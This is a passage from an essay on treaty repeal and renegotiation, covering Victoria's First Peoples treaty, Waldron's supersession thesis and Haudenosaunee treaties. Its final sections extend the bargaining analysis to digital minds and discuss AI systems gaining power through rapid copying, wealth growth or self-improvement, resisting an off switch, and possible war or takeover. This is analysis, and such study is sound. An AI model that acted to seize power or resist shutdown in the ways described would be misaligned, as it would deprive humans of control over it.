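- They agreed on a Treaty Negotiation Framework, which sets the procedure and the subjects open to negotiation.
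- They established the Yoorrook Justice Commission, an inquiry that took evidence on injustices against Aboriginal people since colonization.

The negotiations took less than a year, from November 2024 to September 2025. Hamilton and Hobbs attribute the speed partly to good relations and partly to the election due in November 2026. The opposition did not support the treaty process, and new governments in Queensland and the Northern Territory had recently abandoned theirs.

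Hobbs (2025) argues in *Victoria's groundbreaking treaty could reshape Australia's relationship with First Peoples* that the long preparation was vital because it gave the government time to understand what a treaty means in practice. He may be right, but the slow start also meant that the treaty, which took effect on 12 December 2025, had been in force for less than a year when voters changed the government.

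### What Gellung Warl can do

The Statewide Treaty Act 2025 created Gellung Warl, whose name means "tip of the spear" in the Gunaikurnai language. It began work on 1 May 2026 and has three arms. The First Peoples' Assembly makes Gellung Warl's main decisions. First Peoples elect most of the assembly's members at least every four years, and each recognized traditional owner group appoints one additional member. Nginma Ngainga Wara monitors the government's performance and can start its own inquiries. Nyerna Yoorrook Telkuna continues the truth-telling work of the Yoorrook commission. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Statewide Treaty Bill 2025* (2025), the assembly appoints the members of the other two arms, but they work independently of it.

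The assembly can address Parliament once a year, meet the Cabinet twice a year and put written questions to ministers, who have 60 days to reply. Any member of Parliament who introduces a bill must table a statement on whether the bill would advance First Peoples' rights.

None of the three arms can compel anyone to do anything. A minister who misses the 60-day deadline faces no legal consequences, according to *Statewide Treaty Bill 2025*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025). The assembly can make rules on how Aboriginal organizations certify that their community accepts a person as Aboriginal, but Parliament can disallow those rules.

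In August 2026, Gellung Warl asked the government to withdraw a bill to end prisoners' guaranteed daily hour outdoors. Parliament passed the bill with Coalition support, and the minister only had to give Gellung Warl a written response, according to UA.News' *Wilson pledges to scrap Victoria Treaty agreement*, which relays an ABC News report.

The funding arrangements are firmer. Gellung Warl receives its money under a special appropriation, a standing authority to spend that does not depend on each year's budget. The Act sets maximum amounts up to the 2028–29 financial year and raises them by 2.5% a year after that. The two sides must review the funding at least every four years unless they agree that a review is unnecessary.

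### A treaty meant to lead to others

The *Statewide Treaty* (2025) committed the First Peoples' Assembly of Victoria and the State of Victoria to keep negotiating over the transfer of powers from the government to Gellung Warl. A later statewide treaty could deal with a specific outcome, a policy area, or the structure of the relationship. The parties had already identified 12 subjects. Individual traditional owner groups would negotiate their own treaties with the state, and Hamilton and Hobbs expected these to cover more contentious matters such as land.

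Every five years, an independent panel of up to three people, at least two of them First Peoples, would assess whether both sides had kept their commitments. Gellung Warl and the government would have six months to respond. As in the Tla'amin treaty in British Columbia, neither side would have to accept an amendment. The first review was not due until about 2030.

Starting small let the government try out the relationship without giving up much, and First Peoples could expect more powers as trust grew. But it also made the treaty easiest to end in its first years, before Gellung Warl had acquired significant powers or many other people had come to rely on it.

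### The election and the plan to repeal

The Coalition announced its plan in October 2025, before the treaty bill had passed, according to National Indigenous Times' *Victorian Opposition vows to scrap Treaty within 100 days if elected*. It won the election of 28 November 2026 by a landslide. The new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed on 1 December that her government would introduce a repeal bill within its first 100 days, which end in early March 2027.

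Wilson wants to replace Gellung Warl with a department called First Nations Victoria, under a minister. The department would be responsible for Closing the Gap, a set of national targets for reducing Indigenous disadvantage. AAP reports that the Coalition also promised an unelected Aboriginal advisory body, with no statute to make it permanent. New Zealand First has a similar plan to move some of the Waitangi Tribunal's work to a ministry.

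Her main reasons are cost and results. She says repeal would save $1 billion over ten years, which she would rather spend on health, education and justice programmes. In *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*, Brennan (2026) points out that this figure leaves out the cost of the new department, which the government has not published. If the department cost an extra $40 million a year, for example, the saving would fall to $600 million. The extra cost could be lower, since Wilson told NITV that the department would combine work that other parts of the government already do.

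Her argument about results is harder to assess, because Gellung Warl had operated for only seven months. Jill Gallagher, who leads the Victorian Aboriginal Community Controlled Health Organisation, thinks the plan would bring back the kind of advisory committee that failed for decades. An opinion article republished by HeadTopics as *Jess Wilson pledges treaty repeal within first 100 days* cites a 2024 review by the Productivity Commission, a federal advisory agency. The review found that governments' reluctance to share decision-making with Indigenous people was a fundamental obstacle to progress on the national targets. This finding is evidence against relying on a department alone, but it does not show that a body with as few powers as Gellung Warl would do better.

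The day after the election, Gellung Warl (2026) invited the new government to meet and called the treaty "eternal". Gellung Warl co-chair Meriki Onus said the two sides shared goals on economic participation, education and health, and that the treaty was the way to achieve them. The Coalition of Peaks, which represents Aboriginal organizations nationally, also supports keeping the treaty.

During the campaign, Gallagher asked Wilson whether she wanted to lead the first government in the world to repeal a treaty (Gooley (2026), in *Sole Aboriginal treaty faces potential axe in Australian election*). The US Congress ended the main terms of a treaty with the Sioux by statute in 1877, so Wilson's government would not be the first to do that. Troy Austin, an assembly member, told NITV that his people had been through this before with ATSIC, an elected national body that Australia's federal Parliament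 abolished in 2005.

### What repeal would end and what it would leave

Parliament can repeal the Act by an ordinary majority in each house. The Coalition has a very large majority in the lower house. In early December officials were still counting votes for the upper house, where One Nation, a right-wing populist party, looked likely to hold the balance of power. One Nation also campaigned for repeal, so a bill will probably pass, though NITV expects no attempt before 2027.

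The Act has a special procedure for its own repeal. Before the main debate on a repeal bill begins, its sponsor must table a statement saying whether the assembly and the Treaty Authority were consulted within a set time and whether the sponsor considered their replies. Some explanations of the Act give the period as six months. If they are right, a government that keeps to Wilson's 100 days will have to say in its statement that it did not consult in time. But the procedure is explicitly not meant to limit Parliament's power to make laws, so a repeal passed without any statement would almost certainly be valid.

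The other treaty institutions have separate legal foundations, and repealing only the 2025 Act would leave several of them in place.

| Institution | Legal basis | After repeal of the 2025 Act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gellung Warl and its three arms | Statewide Treaty Act 2025 | Abolished |
| Treaty Authority | 2022 agreement, supported by Acts of 2018 and 2022 | Continues |
| Self-Determination Fund | 2018 Act | Continues, without any surplus from Gellung Warl |
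| Treaty Negotiation Framework | 2022 agreement under the 2018 Act | Continues, but the state may have no statewide body to negotiate with |
| The signed treaty | Agreement between the assembly and the state | Remains on paper, with uncertain legal force |

Jidda Clark, who chairs the Treaty Authority, has said that neither party can unilaterally terminate the treaty. The text partly supports this, because it has no termination clause and both sides must agree to any amendment in writing. But it also provides that the 2018 and 2025 Acts prevail over the treaty if they conflict with it. The 2025 Act gave effect to the most important commitments, which are the new bodies and their funding. If that Act were repealed, the treaty would still contain promises about matters such as teaching Aboriginal history in schools, but a minister has to approve how schools do this.

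Separate treaties with traditional owner groups could go ahead if Parliament kept the earlier Acts. The Wurundjeri people, whose territory includes much of Melbourne, are already negotiating one. But Parliament could also repeal those Acts, or ministers could decline to sign any treaties.

Repeal would take away First Peoples' new institutions and undo much of a decade's work. They would still be better placed than the Sioux were in 1877 in one respect, because they gave up no land in return for the treaty's promises. The Act also does not affect their native title, the land rights that Australian law recognizes as coming from traditional law.

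### Whether stronger protection would have worked

Unlike Canada's constitution, Australia's does not protect treaty rights. Adding this protection would require a national referendum, and in 2023 voters rejected a more modest proposal for an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament.

Victoria has its own constitution, and some of its provisions can be changed only with the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house. Parliament used this rule in 2021 to protect a ban on fracking. Applying the rule to the treaty would have raised the votes needed for repeal in the 40-member upper house from 21 to 24. That might have stopped a narrow majority, but perhaps not the Coalition and One Nation together.

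A special procedure for repealing the treaty legislation might not have been enforceable. Under the Australia Act 1986, a state parliament can bind its successors to such a procedure only for laws about Parliament's own constitution, powers or procedure. A law giving the assembly the right to address Parliament might qualify, but one establishing a body outside Parliament, such as Gellung Warl, probably would not.

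The same doubt applies to a rule that voters must approve repeal in a referendum. Voters could also have approved the repeal, since about 54% of Victorians voted against the Voice. A federal statute would have been stronger, because federal law overrides state law, but a later federal government could have repealed it.

Transferring more land or money at the start was probably the most practical protection against repeal, like the upfront payment that side A needed in the earlier example. Victoria's treaty instead left land to later negotiations and created no immediate duty to add money to the Self-Determination Fund. A later Parliament could still take back land or money that First Peoples already owned, but this would be harder to defend in public than closing a new agency.

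Legal protection would also have done little to prevent neglect. Nerita Waight, an assembly member at the time of the negotiations, feared that a government might praise the treaty in public while weakening it internally (Matters Journal's *Understanding Victoria’s Historic First Treaty with First Peoples*). The Crown weakened the Robinson annuities in much the same way, without repealing anything.

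### Should a new majority be able to end a treaty?

The democratic case for easy repeal is strong here. The Coalition published its plan more than a year before the election, repeated it during the campaign and won clearly. Labor had negotiated the treaty knowing the opposition was against it, and passed the Act by ordinary majority. If a government could lock in a disputed policy a year before losing office, voters would have less reason to think elections decide anything, and every party would be tempted to do the same.

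Some opponents also object to the treaty in principle. The Institute of Public Affairs, a conservative think tank quoted by Go To Court, argues that the treaty creates a parallel system of government and undermines equality before the law. The Labor government answered that measures to overcome disadvantage caused by discrimination are consistent with equality. People can reasonably disagree about this, which is a reason to let elected representatives decide it and revise their decision later.

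Supporters of entrenchment reply that a treaty is an agreement with another people, so one side's voters should not be able to cancel it alone. First Peoples are too few to protect it with their votes, although they elected their own assembly in April 2026. The opinion article on HeadTopics adds that many people voted for the Coalition because of ambulances, roads and the state budget. With most election promises, many of the party's voters chose it for other reasons, and that would be a poor ground for stopping a government from keeping a promise it had stated so plainly.

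The argument about consent is more persuasive. It would be even stronger if First Peoples had given something up in the treaty, as the Sioux and the Anishinaabe did in theirs. First Peoples can answer that Victoria already has its side of the bargain, because it took their land long ago without any agreement. That answer supports a lasting obligation to make amends, but it doesn't show that Gellung Warl is the only acceptable way to meet it.

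A reasonable compromise would let a majority repeal the Act, but only after a fixed delay and a proper hearing for the people who would lose by it. The consultation procedure comes close to this, although nobody can enforce it. Wilson could follow it and still repeal the Act, but repeal would take some months longer and she might miss her 100-day deadline.

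## Should old terms bind when circumstances change?

Victoria's new government disagrees with a treaty that is barely a year old and wants to end it for that reason. Even someone who approves of the original bargain in a nineteenth-century treaty may doubt that it still makes sense, since the population, the economy and the parties themselves have changed. The traditional legal answer is that the terms still bind. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can alter what justice requires. Other writers, including James Tully and Robert A. Williams Jr., see a treaty as a relationship that both sides must keep renewing.

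### The case for keeping the terms

International lawyers call the rule that agreements must be kept *pacta sunt servanda*. Its defenders point out that states make treaties because circumstances change. Waldron (2006), in *The Half-Life of Treaties*, cites the legal scholar Antony Carty, who argues that states would hardly need binding treaties if nothing changed. Waldron also cites the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, who warned that a state weakens the good faith on which peace depends if it uses every change in circumstances to escape its promises.

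The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a narrow exception, known as *rebus sic stantibus*, or "while things stand thus". Under Article 62, a state can end a treaty over a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use the exception to end a treaty that fixes a boundary, and it cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced.

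The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to apply the exception for changed circumstances. In 1973 it held Iceland to a promise about settling disputes over its fishing limits. In 1997 it ruled that the end of communism had not ended an agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. States have more freedom outside court. East Germany cited the Vienna Convention when it left the Warsaw Pact in late September 1990, days before the country ceased to exist, and nobody seriously objected.

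John Stuart Mill preferred to avoid the problem by giving treaties an end date. In 1870 Russia renounced a ban on keeping a navy in the Black Sea, which it had accepted after losing the Crimean War. Mill condemned Russia for acting alone, but he also wrote that "no treaty is fit to be perpetual" and that nations should bind themselves only as far ahead as they can foresee. A conference in London then condemned unilateral repudiation but largely granted what Russia wanted.

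Holding the parties to a treaty's original terms can help or hurt the weaker one. A strict rule would have left the Black Hills with the Sioux, but it would also hold the Lac La Ronge band to $5 a person forever. Ceded land keeps its value while a fixed payment loses value, so finality tends to favour whoever received the land. Changed circumstances can also strengthen a claim for more compensation. The 1951 peace treaty with Japan limited reparations partly because Japan was poor, and some lawyers have argued that its later prosperity should reopen the question.

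### Waldron's waterholes

An abstract on Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011) divides the argument of Waldron's *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) into three claims. The first is that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice, so nobody can restore the victims to that position. The second is that entitlements fade over time. The third, which Waldron calls the supersession thesis, is that a situation that began unjustly can become just because of later events. He defends this thesis at length in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004).

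He asks the reader to imagine several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. While there is enough water for everyone, group G can fairly keep group F away from its waterhole. Then all the other waterholes nearby dry up. G now has to share with F, even though G acquired its waterhole fairly, so a change in circumstances can alter a property right.

Now suppose that F had forced its way into G's waterhole before the drought, out of greed, and refused to share its own waterhole in return. This was unjust, and F should have left. But when the drought comes, F is entitled to share G's water, as it would have been if it had never invaded. F's continued use of the water is then no longer unjust, even though F is doing the same thing as before.

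In Waldron's last version, the invasion is part of the reason F cannot find water elsewhere. If F had stayed at home, it could have walked to another waterhole in the west, but the journey from G's land is too long. Some people will say that F brought this on itself. Waldron replies that F's infant children did not, and that many of them would die on the way. The circumstances that supersede an injustice can therefore include the results of that injustice.

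Waldron applies this to New Zealand, where he grew up as a descendant of settlers, a background he says must affect his views. He says the population has grown about twentyfold since 1840. The increase was nearer fiftyfold, from roughly 82,000 people in 1840 to four million in 2004, which helps his argument. Farming and technology have also transformed what the land can produce. Waldron accepts that Māori are owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects the idea that land and authority should revert to their original holders as if nothing had happened since.

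The logic is sound, but it proves less than people often think. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron shows only that unjust holdings may become just in certain limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonization of Australia is such a case. Waldron concedes the general point. In a 1992 passage that Christie quotes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, he wrote that everything depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have in fact changed.

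In the waterhole example, people will die without the resource. The example may fit a city of a million people on confiscated land, but it fits a national forest poorly. South Dakota's tribes want federal land in the Black Hills, and the government could return it without making anyone homeless.

Supersession can also be partial. Suppose G's waterhole yields 100 litres a day and each group needs 30 to survive. F's need entitles it to 30 litres, but it is less obvious that F should get 50. In a 2022 reply to his critics, Waldron agreed that supersession is a matter of degree, but denied that the newcomers must always take less because their ancestors did wrong.

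### Does this reward the party that broke the treaty?

If an injustice can expire, a government has a reason to break a treaty, settle the land and wait. Waldron took up this objection in 2004 because he was discussing Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, where people could act on his theory.

He answers that the passage of time changes nothing by itself, and that circumstances may never change in the way the wrongdoer hopes. While an injustice is fresh, everyone should stop or reverse it. The prospect of supersession makes this more urgent, because it adds to the victims' despair. But once circumstances have changed, he thinks it would be wrong to deny people what justice now gives them in order to deter others. He compares this to hanging an innocent man as an example.

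The comparison works for the children at the waterhole, who would suffer for someone else's crime, but less well for a state, which is the same legal party that broke the promise. A court can let people stay in their homes and still make the government pay. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, similarly argues that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to get the land back but not a claim to reparation for having lost it.

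Waldron largely accepted this in his 2022 reply. He wrote that supersession can end the duty to return the land, but that compensation for the original wrong remains due, with something like interest if it goes unpaid. Each further period of wrongful possession can add to the debt.

That could be a large concession. Suppose a state takes land that would rent for $30,000 a year and holds it unjustly for a century before supersession. Waldron leaves unclear whether lost rent counts, but if it does, the state would owe $3 million, or about $78 million with compound interest at 5%. A debt of that size would remove most of the incentive to break a treaty and wait. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that justice should be concerned mainly with the present. Courts do not always award compound interest, and the Sioux received only simple interest.

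### Can a treaty become obsolete?

Waldron had left open whether a treaty could protect a right from supersession. In *The Half-Life of Treaties*, he suggests testing the Treaty of Waitangi against *rebus sic stantibus*, though he says he is not urging the government to repudiate it. He is most interested in political changes. Many Māori now live in cities and look to the state rather than their tribes for welfare and protection. The state has also taken on so many tasks that he doubts it has room for the chiefly authority guaranteed in 1840.

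His main analogy is with the capitulations, treaties that exempted Europeans in the Ottoman Empire from local courts. Turkey declared them obsolete in 1914, and in 1923 the Western powers agreed that they no longer suited a modern sovereign state. An important weakness of the analogy is that Turkey was escaping privileges that stronger powers had enjoyed on its territory, whereas in New Zealand the stronger party would be escaping its promises to the weaker one.

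Bennett and Roughan, in *Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Treaty of Waitangi*, also object that the Crown used its greater power to undermine the tribes' authority, and that Article 62 does not let a party benefit from a change caused by its own breach. Waldron thinks a strict version of that rule would go too far, because East Germany also helped bring about the change it relied on. But East Germany could not control the end of the Cold War, while the Crown chose to confiscate land and take over the tribes' functions.

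Bennett and Roughan also point out that many Māori still look to tribal authorities. They propose that a change should count as fundamental only if nobody could reasonably deny that the old obligations have lapsed. This seems too strict, because one reasonable objector could keep an obsolete term in force. Still, they are right that a treaty with many tribes cannot lapse for all of them just because some have changed.

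The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev begins from present conditions, as Waldron does, but gives history more weight. *From Historical to Enduring Injustice* (2007) proposes focusing on injustices that have roots in the past and continue today. In his 2012 book, *Enduring Injustice*, he argues that they will probably persist unless someone acts, and that their history helps explain what is wrong and how to overcome it. According to a review of the book, he also holds that not every such injustice can be described in terms of economic gains and losses. His account fits the Black Hills well, since the Sioux are poor and still refuse the money. It is less helpful to a people that has prospered despite a broken treaty, although the promise to them was just as binding.

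### Renewal and the Covenant Chain

Under both supersession and finality, a treaty is a set of terms that either still bind or have lapsed. Many Indigenous negotiators understood their treaties differently. Kenneth Coates, a historian cited by Waldron, writes that First Nations in Canada expected their treaties to be arrangements between allies and to change with their needs. If an old treaty promised a medicine chest, for instance, they can argue that the promise now means modern health care.

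Tully defends this approach in *Strange Multiplicity* (1995), arguing that peoples can share a country justly if they recognize each other, preserve each other's institutions unless both agree to change them, and settle terms by consent and keep seeking that consent. Williams, a Lumbee legal scholar, studied treaty councils from 1600 to 1800 in *Linking Arms Together* (1997). He found that Native diplomats spoke of treaty partners as relatives who owed each other help in hard times, and that they expected both sides to restate the bond through ceremony and gifts.

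The Covenant Chain is the best-known example. In 1677 the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State, made agreements at Albany with New York and other English colonies. Speakers compared the alliance to a silver chain that would tarnish unless both sides polished it. The two sides met regularly, often at Albany, to mourn the dead, hear complaints about traders and land fraud, and repeat their commitments. A speaker presented a string or belt of wampum (shell beads) with each important point, and the belts helped later generations remember the agreements. The Haudenosaunee regarded British gifts of cloth, guns and gunpowder as part of the alliance.

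These councils gave the Haudenosaunee a way to complain, and for a time the British had good reason to listen. In 1753 the Mohawk leader Hendrick told New York's governor that the Covenant Chain was broken, largely because of land frauds. Britain expected war with France and needed the Haudenosaunee as allies, so officials in London ordered a new council, which met at Albany in 1754. Even there, colonial agents obtained Haudenosaunee land through dubious deeds.

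After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back gifts to Native nations, including ammunition. Many nations around the Great Lakes went to war in 1763, and some Seneca, the westernmost Haudenosaunee, joined them. Britain then restored much of the old diplomacy. But in 1783 it signed a peace treaty with the United States that did not mention its Native allies. At Fort Stanwix the next year, American commissioners treated the Haudenosaunee as a defeated people, took hostages and demanded land.

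The councils worked while each side needed the other. They probably made the alliance last longer by catching disputes early, but they did not create the need for it. When France left, the British could stop paying for the alliance, and they changed their minds only after a war.

### The cloth from Canandaigua

The United States soon needed Haudenosaunee goodwill because it was fighting other Native nations in Ohio. In the Treaty of Canandaigua of November 1794, it returned some of the land taken from the Seneca in 1784 and promised never to claim the lands it recognized as belonging to the Haudenosaunee. It also agreed to spend $4,500 a year, forever, on clothing and other useful goods. Either side could take complaints to the other, with the Haudenosaunee taking theirs to the president or his agent.

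The government still sends cloth every year. At 1.5% inflation, $4,500 would now buy about 3% of what it bought in 1794, so each person's share is tiny. Haudenosaunee leaders value the cloth as proof that the United States still acknowledges the treaty, but sending it costs the government little. The government kept sending it in the 1960s even as it built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land in breach of the same treaty.

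The Oneida, another Haudenosaunee nation, lost most of their land to New York State in purchases that violated federal law. In the 1990s they bought some of it back and claimed that the city of Sherrill could not tax it. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005, reasoning that they had waited too long and the area had changed too much. Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* compares this reasoning to Waldron's. The Court's reasoning is harsher in one way, since Waldron gives no weight to delay alone and the Oneida had little access to federal courts for such claims until 1974.

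Renewal also raises a problem of interpretation. Borrows (2006), in *Ground-rules*, wants judges to read treaties in light of present legal principles that respect Indigenous rights. Waldron worries that people will decide what seems fair today and then attribute it to the treaty, so that the treaty itself has no effect on the result. The risk is real when the text is short, but judges can limit it by keeping to the purpose of a particular promise. In Washington State, judges added conservation limits to the fishing clause and capped the tribes' share at what they need for a moderate living. The tribes still have an enforceable right that nobody would have given them based on present fairness alone.

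### End dates in agreements between states

States often do what Mill recommended. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled how states that are unsure who will gain from an agreement can try it for a limited period and then renegotiate. In her model, this makes sense if they will learn a lot in that time and renegotiating is not too burdensome. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, partly because some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently before seeing how the treaty worked.

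In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos found that agreements were more likely to have an end date when the parties were uncertain about future conditions. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. She and her team coded each agreement's provisions and the problems its parties faced, then tested statistically whether the provisions were related to the problems.

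This is good evidence that end dates serve a purpose and are not just signs of distrust. It helps explain why states choose them, but it doesn't show whether weaker parties do better with them. The states in her sample could usually decline to sign or refuse to renew. When a trade agreement expires, each country keeps its territory and goes back to its own tariffs. If a land treaty's payments expired after 25 years, the state would still have the land, and the people that ceded it would have little left to offer in a new negotiation.

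An expiry date helps the weaker side when the stronger side wants the agreement to continue. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The other countries agreed in return for a stronger review process and new statements on disarmament. After that, they no longer had an expiry date to bargain with.

### Why frequent renegotiation can hurt the weaker side

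Each renegotiation reflects the balance of power at the time. Suppose a treaty divides 100 units every decade, and a people whose power is declining gets 50 at first. If the parties renegotiate every decade, its share falls by 10 units each time.

| Decade | Fixed terms, kept | Renegotiated every decade | Fixed terms, broken after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
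| 3 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 100 |

Fixed terms are better for the weaker side only if the stronger side keeps them for more than 30 years. Because the stronger side may not keep them that long (the commitment problem), neither fixed nor renegotiable terms are always safer. Renegotiation gives the stronger side less reason to break the treaty outright, because it can get much of what it wants at the next meeting.

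Later rounds of negotiation can go very badly for the weaker side, as they did in the United States. Spirling found that terms grew harsher as American power increased. By 1876, negotiation with the Sioux was only a formality.

The balance of power does not always shift in the same direction, though. The Cree got much better terms from Quebec in 2002 than in 1975, once they showed they could obstruct its dams. A people that expects to gain leverage should want frequent reviews, but one that expects to lose it would do better to agree on a formula early, as Waikato-Tainui did, and to insist that the existing terms continue whenever talks fail.

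## How a growing digital population would change the bargain

So far the treaties have been between human peoples. A digital population would be made up of AI systems or other minds running on computers that might have interests or entitlements of their own. If humans ever made an agreement with one, the digital population could go from being much the weaker side at the signing to much the stronger ten years later.

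Researchers dispute whether any present AI system has interests. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that there is no agreed test for consciousness or for moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake. They add that many popular accounts allow for some existing systems having both to some degree. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent gave a 4.5% chance that a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The sample probably overrepresents people who take the possibility seriously. Many of the bargaining problems would arise even if no AI system felt anything, as long as such systems pursued goals and could obstruct humans who got in their way.

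### Two ways to assign the historical roles

Humans now write the rules, as the settler states did. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. She cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and her developer does not let her form political views because those views might annoy customers. If digital minds like Emma existed, they would be in the position of the Sioux in 1877, and humans might ignore or cancel their promises to them.

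Within a few decades of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, settlers far outnumbered Māori. A digital population could grow even faster, and humans would then be in the position of Māori.

The settler states both wrote the law and gained in numbers. At least at first, humans would write the law while digital minds gained in numbers. An agreement may therefore have to protect digital minds while humans control the courts and the hardware, and protect humans once they are outnumbered. This gives humans a selfish reason to set up a fair court early, since they may need it later, but only a modest one, because a digital majority could abolish the court.

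Early protections for one side can also weaken the other later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. Suppose digital minds own 1% as much as humans do, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. They would own as much as humans in about 20 years without breaking any law.

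Unlike the settlers, digital minds would arrive only if humans made them, so humans could limit their numbers, at least at first. But a government might find companies that profit from every additional copy as hard to restrain as Congress found squatters.

### Copies, speed and claims on resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary principles of fairness could give digital minds much stronger claims than humans have. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and each copy would start as an adult. Digital minds would probably also need few resources. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

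Given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could also think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would experience 5,000 years between reviews held every five years. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman infer that humans would need extremely stable institutions. If a digital society had one war, revolution or mass confiscation per century of its own time, a human would have to survive 800 of them to reach the age of 80.

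Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. It might feel more intense pleasure, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that their paper confuses minds that individually gain more with populations that merely outnumber humans. This seems right, and the difference matters for a treaty. Large numbers would strain voting and per-person payments even if every digital mind had ordinary needs, while greater individual benefit matters mainly when someone has to divide scarce resources according to need.

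Suppose a country pays out $1 trillion a year as an equal basic income to 100 million people, or $10,000 each. If 900 million digital minds also qualify, everyone gets $1,000, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would not keep a human alive. With equal votes, digital minds would also make up 90% of the electorate and could rewrite the tax and property laws.

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both sides well. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, someone who cared only about total welfare would be almost fully satisfied, and humans could still be very rich because digital minds would have made the economy so large. But the economy would have to be 10,000 times its present size for humans to have as much in total as they have now. If it were only 100 times as large, they would have 1% as much.

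They think such an arrangement is harder to keep than to describe, because the stronger side might later take everything. This is the commitment problem again, with humans as the side losing power.

### Why the two sides might fail to agree

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with humans' goals, and which can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. If AI systems passed through this middle range quickly, there would be little time to build institutions while both sides still had a reason to use them.

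The two sides may fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, and many peaceful divisions would give both more than that. But if humans put their own chance of winning at 80% and the AI systems put theirs at 60%, they expect 64 and 48. Those add up to 112, so no division of the 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

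Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into odds of winning a war, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and each side has an incentive to bluff. He also expects many humans to be overconfident because they will assume AI systems can only ever be obedient tools.

A second obstacle is a sudden shift in power, as in the earlier example with sides A and B. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually. AI systems might instead gain abilities abruptly during training, or speed up their own improvement. Some of the things in dispute would also be sources of power. Allowing AI systems a little self-improvement would make them a little stronger in the next negotiation, while accepting an off switch would make them weaker.

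Even if a conflict began, both sides might want to limit it. Human enemies often do this with focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the taboo on nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

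AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory comparable to those of humans, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Both sides could therefore want restraint and still not know what limits the other would observe. The land treaties set clearer limits, since everyone could tell that a miner in the Black Hills was on the wrong side of a boundary.

These obstacles are real, but they don't show that war is likely. Goldstein assumes that the goals conflict and that AI systems could act together on a large scale. He also leaves aside cases in which one side is overwhelmingly stronger. The history of Indigenous treaties suggests that in those cases a broken promise is more likely than a war.

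### Reviews by date and reviews by measurement

Suppose a country has a constant 10 million humans and starts with 10,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every year. The digital population would be 32 times as large after five years, or 320,000, and about 33,000 times as large after fifteen years, the interval in the Tla'amin treaty, or about 328 million.

| Years after signing | Digital minds | Share of the population |
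|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 51% |
| 15 | 328 million | 97% |

If power follows numbers, humans could dictate the terms at a review after five years but would have little influence at one after fifteen. With reviews only every fifteen years, the two sides would never negotiate while they were evenly matched. Slow negotiations would add to the problem. Ngāti Hāua negotiated with the Crown for nine years, in which time the digital population would have grown 512-fold.

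Nobody knows whether yearly doubling is realistic. Caviola and Saad asked how fast digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were two years to match the capacity of a million humans and five years to match that of a billion. That is about ten doublings in three years, much faster than in the table. But capacity for welfare is not a head count, and some respondents expected far slower growth. Even without those who answered "never", the average time to reach a billion was 89 years. Respondents also mentioned limits such as energy, computing power, weak demand and government bans.

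A fixed review date is hard for officials to overlook, which would have helped the Anishinaabe, but it is easy to plan around. A developer could wait until the day after a review to release millions of copies, and the other side would have no scheduled chance to respond for years. The side gaining strength can also stall the talks, because each month of delay improves its position.

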